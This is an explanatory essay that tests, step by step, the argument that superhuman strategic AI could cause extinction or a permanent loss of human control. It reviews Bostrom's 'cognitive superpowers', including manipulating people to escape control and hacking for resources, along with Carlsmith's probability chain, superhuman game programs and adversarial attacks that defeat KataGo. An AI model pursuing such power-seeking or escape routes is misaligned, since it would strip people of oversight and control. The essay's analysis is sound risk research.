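# From Superhuman Strategy to Existential Risk: the Argument Step by Step

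## The argument and the steps it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) beats the best human players at nearly every classic strategy game, and armed forces now use it in planning and weapons research. Some researchers argue that such capabilities, once general and strong enough, could lead to human extinction or to people permanently losing control of their future. Others say this argument skips steps. The dispute is years old but only reached a wide audience in September 2026.

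Early that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people at nearly everything. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI pursue what its makers intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he rated the risk from present models as low but feared the systems that might follow once AI improves AI.

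Critics asked how AI would kill us. Steinberg wrote "But how, exactly?" in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a Chicago newspaper column, and Brumfiel (2026) asked much the same question on American public radio in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, granted a rogue and vastly smarter AI for the sake of argument, but still thought that killing eight billion people would be much harder than ending civilization. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the arguments "sci-fi". The same article quotes Coxon's admission that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, criticized the framing, which he thinks the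 industry imposed on the public. That may well explain why people listened to Coxon, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

Written scenarios exist. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points to a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that sorts the ways AI might kill everyone into classes and gives an example of each. Gowers, a mathematician who calls himself far too uncertain to push any position, also complains more generally that most people stop at the first objection that comes to mind and never hear the standard reply, let alone the response to that reply.

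*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about extinction risk. The study used language models (AI trained on text) to extract the premises behind opinions that guests gave on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions in 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% in the debate over jobs. Opponents disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. They rarely disagreed about current facts, and on extinction they seldom disagreed about values. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the result is a reason to examine each step of the argument separately, since evidence can change forecasts and causal claims.

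### Terms

A *strategic domain* is an activity in which the outcome depends on opponents who also plan, such as board games, war, diplomacy or cyber conflict. *Superhuman* means reliably better than the best people at a stated task, under stated conditions. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, shows why the conditions matter. It rates White as clearly winning in certain blocked positions where White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and where a human player sees an obvious draw. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* offers this as a reason to deny that Stockfish is a chess superintelligence at all, but Stockfish is still superhuman in games that begin from the normal starting position.

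An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Archer's point that killing everyone would be difficult therefore addresses extinction but not loss of control. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. *Takeoff* is the period, whether weeks or years, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The last two terms are connected because a short takeoff would leave rivals little time to catch up.

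Definitions can also assume the conclusion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Such a system outperforms every general staff by definition. The open questions are whether training will produce a system that meets the definition and, if so, by how wide a margin.

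### Three forms of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has long used chess to answer demands for a mechanism. His essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, starts from Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. A weak player trying to predict Kasparov's next move can only guess the move that looks best to them, and would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger of the two means expecting a game between them to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict any of the turns but can predict the arrival.

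The current version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on that site, replaces Kasparov with Stockfish 17 and extends the point beyond chess. It argues that as an AI gets smarter, its individual steps become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it was steering toward. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, similarly compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes his conclusion that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

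In chess one can say how safe the prediction is. Players have Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength from which the expected score between two players follows. If the ratings are *a* and *b*, the first player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). The blogger titotal, an amateur, estimates his own rating at about 1100 and gives Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549. The gap of 2,449 points works out to about one chance in 1.3 million. (The formula is crude at such distances, as titotal says, and the true chance is probably smaller.)

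The analogy does answer one objection, since being unable to name the winning move is no evidence that there isn't one. But the airport story depends on conditions that Yudkowsky lists himself: the driver must want the passenger to catch the flight, plan well enough, and know the city. He observes that the last of these is a relation between the driver and the city. For AI, the matching questions are what goals the system has, how well it plans, and how well it knows a world that has no written rulebook. Confidence in Stockfish also rests on an enormous record of games, and no such record exists for contests between humanity and something smarter.

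The argument also needs strategic tasks to leave enough room for a machine to beat people. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* notes that no machine can outperform people at tic-tac-toe, and leaves open how much room for improvement remains in strategically important tasks. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* raises the same doubt using the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and decisively beat Stockfish in 2017. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and did what strong players do more consistently, without finding a secret shortcut to victory. A reader's comment on that essay objects that Go looks different, and that ordering tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by the richness of their possible strategies leads to a different extrapolation.

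Yudkowsky's fable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* mocks people who doubt that large gaps in skill exist. Its Mr. Humman reasons that a rival with three times his practice might be perhaps 10% better at forking two pieces with a knight, but then declines to bet on the game. The mockery is fair for chess, where anyone can measure the gap, but whether war has gaps that large is the question in dispute. Chess players also start with equal forces, unlike rivals in the real world, and a material advantage can offset a gap in skill. When Stockfish had to play without its queen, titotal beat it on the first attempt.

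Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the argument a different shape in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Strategy is one item there among six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the relevant chapter, lists them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, with which an AI raises its own intelligence;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
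- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for making the money that pays for the rest.

The list is forceful because an AI could use one skill on it to gain the others. An AI with strong research skills and no social skills could build the social skills. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 8* described other routes: an AI could recruit human AI researchers through manipulation, raise funds to hire them through hacking or commerce, or sell new technology. If these routes work, an AI needs only one of the six skills to begin with, so showing that it is poor at diplomacy, for example, does little to weaken the argument.

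This version of the argument has two problems. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom often lists considerations without stating what follows from them, so a critic has to reconstruct the premises before testing them. The second problem is that Bostrom defines a superpower relative to the other agents around. AI Impacts concludes that an AI should therefore be compared with people who have the best available technology, including other AI systems. An AI that could easily outperform the generals of 2014 might have no advantage over a military staff whose tools are nearly as capable as it is.

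A state or a company could also turn a lead in AI into domination, with systems that do exactly what their owners ask. ABC News reports that many AI researchers see the main danger in people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. This version of the argument depends on the lead lasting, whatever goals the systems themselves might have. The computer scientist Yann LeCun denies that it would last. According to Koçak and colleagues, he reasons that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor keeps a decisive advantage. Domination by people would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity as a whole could never again change course, as under a permanent regime that no one could remove, so an empire that fell after a century would not qualify.

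### The chain

All three versions draw on the same set of claims, though each leans on some and passes over others. In order, they are:

1. **Skill in a bounded game.** Programs reliably beat the best people where the rules are fixed and a simulator, a program that plays out those rules quickly, lets them practice without limit.
2. **Transfer to the open world.** Comparable skill is possible in war, politics and cyber conflict, where rules shift and each side hides facts from the other.
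3. **Skill outweighs resources.** The better planner wins even against an opponent with more people, money and weapons.
4. **Designs become working weapons.** Better ideas get through laboratories, tests and factories and come out as usable force.
5. **The lead grows fast enough.** One side pulls far ahead before others can copy, steal or catch up.
6. **Rivals cannot retaliate.** The leader can attack or coerce even nuclear-armed states without suffering an unacceptable answer.
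7. **Someone or something is willing.** A government, a company, a small group or an AI system with aims of its own uses the power.
8. **Humanity cannot recover.** The result is extinction or a permanent loss of control, and not a disaster that survivors eventually repair.

The first claim is the best established and the least alarming. Someone who uses the chess analogy asserts the second and third claims more or less together and says little about the fourth, fifth or sixth. Bostrom's list mainly concerns the fourth and fifth. For a state or company seeking domination, willingness is easy to imagine, and the argument depends almost entirely on the fifth and sixth claims.

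A slower path does not need all of these claims. AI Impacts describes AI systems that gradually accumulate money and influence because they are better than people at getting them, until they effectively control the future. No one has to win a war on that path, so the fourth and sixth claims are unnecessary. But it depends even more on the third, and AI Impacts says it does not know why a difference in intelligence should eventually outweigh every difference in starting resources. It adds that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, and that someone should explain why they have not taken over.

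AI error is a separate route to catastrophe that does not require superhuman strategy. A government can start a nuclear war by trusting a mediocre system's false warning or following its bad advice in a crisis. The first six claims are irrelevant to this route, and a weaker AI may be more dangerous than a stronger one. ABC News cites a 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because of strict safeguards in command and control. RAND added that this could change if states build models into the decision chain or if models gain unauthorized access.

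### Putting numbers on a chain

AI Impacts calls the soundness of the argument "a quantitative question, not an analytical one", which depends on how capable and how misaligned the systems are and how easy the destruction would be. The best-known attempt to put numbers on the argument is a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith split the catastrophe into enabling steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The report concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help them do so.

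| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars | 0.65 | 0.14 |
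| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5% by 2070. A year later Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

The fifth row's single estimate of 0.4 covers nearly everything about strategy, including skill versus resources, weapons, the speed of takeoff and the strength of rivals. Changing it to 0.1 and leaving the other estimates alone gives a total of 1.3%, while changing it to 0.9 gives 11.6%. The first two rows look more likely now than when Carlsmith estimated them. If a reader treats them as certain, the other four original estimates multiply to just under 10%. The total excludes domination by a state or company with obedient AI, because Carlsmith scored only misaligned systems.

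Yudkowsky thinks estimates of this type mislead, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, Trump's chance of clearing all six was about 2%, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky's explanation, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people update too little when they only imagine that the early stages have come true, forget that there may be other ways to reach the end, and prefer middling probabilities. Such probabilities shrink fast when multiplied, so ten steps at 0.8 each give about 11%.

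For any three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The estimate goes wrong when someone fills in the later terms without taking the earlier events into account. Suppose six steps each have a 50% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds, and every step succeeds 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all six is now about 27%. This is because once the first three steps have happened, the world is almost certainly the favorable kind, so the fourth has about a 90% chance.

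Careful forecasters can avoid the mistake. Jeff Kaufman, whose staged estimate Yudkowsky had criticized, replied in a note appended to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that all his figures were already conditional. He said he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. Carlsmith's figures are conditional too. It is harder to say whether they adequately account for the earlier steps having happened, because there is no formula for how surprised to be by an event that hasn't happened.

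Soares objects to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, which needs all six conditions to hold, with Soares's view that any one of several conditions is enough to cause the catastrophe. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares put the probability of catastrophe above 77%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* notes that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, but that one can instead ask what must go right for the world to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Survival then requires a long list of conditions, and multiplying their probabilities lowers the estimate for survival instead of the estimate for catastrophe.

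*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite trick, in which someone lists many routes to disaster, gives each a slightly generous probability and adds them up. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 65% if they are independent, and can be as low as 10% if they all depend on the same underlying condition. The essay adds that people rarely do the sum, and instead just call the case for disaster disjunctive and rely on the length of the list to persuade.

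Both warnings apply to the eight claims above. The second through fifth all depend on how far AI ends up exceeding people in general ability, so a reader who accepts two of them on good evidence should consider the other two more likely. The sixth is less tied to the rest, because skill at planning does not by itself make submarines and warheads easier to find. The slow accumulation of influence and the route through error each add to the total risk, but they are not independent of the other steps either, since a world careful enough to keep AI out of nuclear decisions is probably more careful about the rest.

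## How machines came to beat people at games of strategy

Nearly thirty years of evidence supports the first claim in the argument, that programs reliably beat the best people at games with fixed rules. The method these programs use works only under certain conditions, and the later claims depend on how widely those conditions hold.

### The recipe

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched huge numbers of continuations and scored the resulting positions with a handwritten formula. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks first trained on records of human games. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes the next step in chess, when AlphaZero learned purely by self-play, training against copies of itself, and overtook the best programs with handwritten scoring.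 Stockfish later switched to a neural network for its scoring too.

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses AlphaZero's method. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. A single neural network takes the position as input and produces two main outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning from that position. Both outputs are useless until the network is trained.

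The program also searches before it moves. It follows one line of play at a time from the current position, and in the standard version of the method it takes, at each step, the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average predicted result of the lines that have gone through that move so far, P is the policy head's probability for it, N counts the lines that have passed through the position, n counts those that continued with this move, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves that the policy head rates highly and keeps returning to them only if the positions they lead to hold up. Each line stops at a position that is new to the search. The value head scores that position, and the score feeds into the average for every move along the line. Go programmers call each such line a *visit*, and more visits mean stronger play.

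KataGo trains by playing against itself using this search. Training then adjusts the policy head to better match the moves the search chose, and the value head to better predict the actual result of the game. Because the search picks better moves than the network does alone, training on them improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. The program can therefore improve without anyone giving it examples of good moves.

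In a simpler form of self-play, the program trains without search. It plays whole games against itself, and training then makes it more likely to choose moves that turned out better than its value estimate predicted and less likely to choose those that turned out worse. Two of the recent programs described below learned this way.

### Why hidden information makes it harder

In chess and Go, the right move depends only on the position, but in poker the opponent can also infer something about a player's cards from a bet.

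Suppose a poker player bets 100 into a pot of 100 on the last round. The opponent must pay 100 to call and stands to win 200, so calling breaks even if exactly a third of such bets are bluffs. If the player never bluffs, a good opponent folds, and the player's strongest hands earn only the 100 already in the pot. If half of these bets are bluffs, the opponent always calls and the bluffs lose money. The profit from betting a strong hand therefore depends on what the player would have done with a weak one. The bluffs also have to be unpredictable, since an opponent who could identify them would call only those bets. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a decision's value in such games depends on what the players did earlier and also on what they would have done in situations that never arose.

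This creates a problem for search, which *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates with a version of matching pennies. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 point from Player 2 if both choose heads, 2 points if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. The best strategy for each player is to choose randomly, with a 2/3 probability of heads, which earns Player 1 an average of 2/3 of a point per game.

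If Player 1 searches for the best move on the assumption that Player 2 plays this way, heads earns an average of 2/3 × 1 and tails earns 1/3 × 2. These are equal, so the search rates always choosing heads as highly as any other strategy. But Player 2 can then switch to tails and never lose anything. Only the random mixture guarantees Player 1 an average of 2/3 against every opponent.

A program trained by self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that favors rock learns to beat itself with paper, then scissors, then rock again.

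For years, machines were clearly better than the best people only at games with little hidden information. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did the same at multiplayer poker in 2019. Their methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, according to Sokota and colleagues, but this is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. According to *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), AlphaStar rivaled top professionals at the real-time war game StarCraft II in 2019, and Cicero reached human level in 2022 at Diplomacy, where players negotiate in ordinary language. DeepNash played Stratego at expert level in 2022, after a project that took dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computation, but the best human players were still stronger.

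### Stratego, dark chess and Generals.io

Stratego is a war game played on a 10-by-10 board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, and the opponent learns a piece's type only when it fights. Whoever captures the enemy flag wins. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos, in which one network arranges the pieces and another moves them. To keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies, training holds the program close to random play at first, then gradually loosens this constraint while making smaller and smaller changes to the program. A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from records of self-play games, which show what those pieces actually were. In a match, Ataraxos uses these guesses to draw plausible enemy arrangements, plays candidate moves out to a depth of 40,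 and shifts its probabilities toward the moves that did well. It then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The whole process takes a little over a second per move.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. Niemeijer earned extra money for each win or draw, had time between games to look for weaknesses, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

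Training took a week on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), plus four days on four GPUs for the guessing network, and cost a few thousand dollars. The self-play run used about 1/500 as much computation as the earlier Stratego project. Sokota and colleagues also used the same techniques to beat three leading players of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego, and to set new records for AI at Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

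*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess. In this game, players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Obscuro does not use self-play. It lists every position consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It then looks for a pair of strategies for that sample that neither player could improve on alone. It leaves out positions when it can infer that the opponent knows it has ruled them out, because reasoning about what each player knows of the other's knowledge would otherwise make the problem unmanageable. Stockfish scores the positions at the end of each line as though nothing were hidden.

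Obscuro needs some randomness, but too much weakens its play. It normally chooses among no more than three moves, and with this limit it scored 70% against a version without it. Running on consumer hardware, it won 97 of 100 games against people of varying skill, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4.

Generals.io is an online game in which two players spread armies across a mostly hidden map until one captures the other's base. Both players move every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained in seven days on four GPUs to play the game. The network has about 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In training, it played only against the current version of itself and learned only from who won. Running on a laptop, it then played on the public ladder for two months, came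 first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

The network also seems to have learned to infer where the hidden enemy is. Straka and colleagues found a component whose attention peaked on the correct small block of the map on 32% of turns after first contact but before the enemy base came into view. Chance would give 1.6%. They caution that this does not prove the component guides the network's moves.

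### How large the margins are

The Elo formula from the Stockfish example puts such results on a common scale, counting a draw as half a win. Every 400 points of rating gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A player who is 800 points behind therefore has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10²) = 1/101, or about one point per hundred games, which could be one win or two draws. Conversely, a score *s* implies a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

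| Match | Result for the program | Score | Implied Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | 85% | about 300 |
| Obscuro against the top-ranked player | 16 wins, 4 losses | 80% | about 240 |
| Generals.io agent against the first of the two strongest humans | 189 wins, 67 losses | 74% | about 180 |
| Generals.io agent against the second | 32 wins, 18 losses | 64% | about 100 |

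The 20-game matches leave a lot of room for error. Obscuro's 80% is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The best chess programs seem to be much further ahead than this. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of language models, gives Magnus Carlsen's rating on chess.com as 2839, roughly 700 points below the figure that titotal uses for Stockfish, though the two scales differ. The gap is smaller in games with hidden information partly because even perfect play involves gambling, and some gambles fail. Sokota and colleagues warn that randomness can make Elo gaps in Stratego look smaller than the difference in skill. Whatever that difference, the weaker side still wins some games. The stronger of the two Generals.io players lost the series heavily but won about one game in four, a much better chance than an amateur has against Stockfish.

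Extra thinking time also brought diminishing returns. When Zhang and Sandholm doubled Obscuro's time per move from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth, it scored 56.4% against the faster version, a gain of about 45 Elo points. Going from 8 seconds to 16 gained only about 16 points. These results come from one program with one kind of search, so better methods could still improve play much more than extra time does. But the chess analogy depends on there being room to improve on the best human play, and these results bear on how much room there is.

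### General language models

The programs above each play one game or a few related ones. General language models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude are far weaker players, though they have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS*, OpenAI's o3 was the only model tested that did better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is about 611. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models. None beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

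Bhaskar and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They rated Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 4 or 5 points in a hundred games against that grandmaster. Its main problem is consistency. In ordinary positions from human games, Gemini chose a move that cut its expected win rate by 10% or more about one time in nine. The latest models may well do better.

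Special training closes most of the gap. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates the rating of a language model trained on chess at 2630, higher than about 90% of human grandmasters. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to Leela, a chess network. They then had the model analyze the positions after its most promising moves and learn from the combined analysis. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. When they removed Leela from the first version, the rating dropped to 514, so most of the initial skill came from Leela.

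Results also vary widely among leading general models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a chess tournament between models available in February 2026. Each model received the position as text, had to work out the legal moves itself, and lost after four illegal attempts in a row. On a scale where the weakest model has zero, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 236. Both were among the best general models at the time, so the gap suggests that a language model's chess skill depends more on the details of its training than on its overall ability.

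The same project has models play two-player poker and Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority lies to the rest. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places at Werewolf, and credited them with spotting players whose votes contradicted their public claims. The ranking compares models only with one another, so it does not show how they would do against skilled people. (Language models have also played simulated nuclear crises, which raise different problems.)

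A language model's own chess rating may not matter much to the larger argument, because a general system that can run software can run Stockfish. It would need strategic skill of its own in areas where nobody has built a specialist program.

### How weak players beat a superhuman one

Elo ratings assume that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent. Wang and colleagues found an exception in Go. They trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internals.

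The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. After Wang and colleagues blocked this attack, training produced a more robust adversary. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it.

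This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. At that setting KataGo is already much stronger than any human. With 10 million visits per move, it still lost 72% of the time. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe this circular pattern of wins. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

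KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program held up well against the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the repaired versions. One used a variant of the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, gives this adversary's win rate as 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another used a different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

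They also tried a longer arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat the defender. With a reasonable amount of search, the final defender won nearly all its games against the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was at fault. The new program, which was just short of superhuman, also lost to the cyclic attack.

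The repairs stopped known attacks, and new attacks that succeeded usually needed more computing or won less often when KataGo searched deeply. But none of the repairs gave general protection, even in a game where the opponent can only place a stone or pass. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots, so nothing in its training exposes them.

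These defeats contradict Robert Miles's claim, at least as a general rule, that one cannot expect to win against a superior opponent. But they depended on playing an enormous number of practice games against a copy that never changed. Someone attacking an AI system on public sale might have that opportunity. People in conflict with an AI they could not copy or rehearse against would have to find its blind spots during the conflict. Niemeijer was closer to that situation when he had three weeks to probe Ataraxos, and he found little.

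### What the games have in common

All of these games have fixed and complete rules, which allow Obscuro to list every position its opponent could be in and the Ataraxos guessing network to learn from the true positions of hidden pieces. Cicero is a partial exception, because no rules determine what another player will say in a negotiation. Its makers trained it partly on records of human games.

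Games of strategy also have a clear winner. The Generals.io agent was trained only on that result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, although its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. But Straka and colleagues had to start with the two bases close together and move them apart in stages. At full distance, an untrained program almost never captures the enemy base, so it has almost no wins to learn from.

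Finally, each game has a fast, accurate simulator. Ataraxos played 163 million training games in a week. At half an hour each, these would take a person playing day and night about 9,300 years. The Generals.io simulator runs more than 40 million turns per second on one GPU. To check its accuracy, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games, and the simulated board matched the official one on every square at every turn. Mistakes during training used up only computing time, and what the program learned in the simulator also held in the real game. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", which leaves open whether such simulators could ever be built for war or politics.

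## Whether skill at games carries over to war and politics

No simulator of war or politics is nearly as accurate as the ones that trained the game programs. A Stratego simulator only has to apply the rules. A war simulator would also have to predict how a cabinet reacts to losing a city, whether conscripts keep fighting and which neutral countries join in. The rules can also change, since a state can introduce a new weapon, break a treaty or find an ally halfway through. Results in war and politics come slowly and are hard to interpret. The result of a Go game is known as soon as it ends, while historians still argue over which decisions mattered in wars that ended a century ago.

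These differences are a serious obstacle to training. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a game program can try a move, see what happens, then return to the same position and try another. Nobody can do that with a real crisis. They add that if each action might lead to a dead end, a system rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions learns less as the series grows. With a 1% chance of a dead end at every step, an untrained system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and through 500 steps only 0.7% of the time. The makers of the Generals.io agent avoided this problem by starting with easier games. Armies can hold exercises, but they cannot repeat a small, easy version of a real war a million times to train a system.

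### Gambles against competent opponents

The political scientist Alex Weisiger thinks more training would not remove the obstacle. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he asks what a country would gain in war if it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He expects real advantages but thinks people could easily overstate them. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, as poker players do when they bluff. If each side varies its choices, no plan works against everything the other side might do, and even a perfect intelligence will lose "a significant portion of the time".

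His main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany misled the Allies about where its main attack would come, and they sent large forces into the Low Countries while German armor came through the Ardennes. The plan would have failed if French and British generals had understood it sooner and turned those forces around to encircle the attackers. An AGI might have identified the attack as the best gamble available, but the attack could still have failed.

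Weisiger makes a similar point about the battlefield. Troops who disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time are very hard to break through, and a planner that finds the route with the fewest losses still has to take those losses. A successful innovation also gives the enemy a reason to develop a counter. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger sees more room for superhuman skill in cyber conflict, but notes that an AI has no reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to a network. He also expects a newly deployed military AI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find, as happened with KataGo.

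The game results support part of this. Even Ataraxos lost a game of Stratego to Niemeijer, but it won 15 of the 20 they played. In a game full of gambles, the better player still wins most of the time unless the opponent is also close to perfect, which the Allied generals of 1940 were not.

The number of gambles a planner takes, and what happens after a loss, may matter more than whether any one gamble is safe. A planner that wins 60% of its contests has about an 85% chance of winning the majority of 25 independent contests. If it wins 80% but needs five wins in a row, with any loss final, its chance of success is only 33%. A rich state can lose battles and carry on, so a modest edge would help it a great deal. An AI system whose owners would shut it down after one failed grab for power is in the second situation, so Weisiger's argument applies to it much more strongly.

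### Long plans and the limits of prediction

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science, but they doubt that it will have much of an advantage at long-term strategy. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. Winning a chess game also counts as short-term. Raising a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

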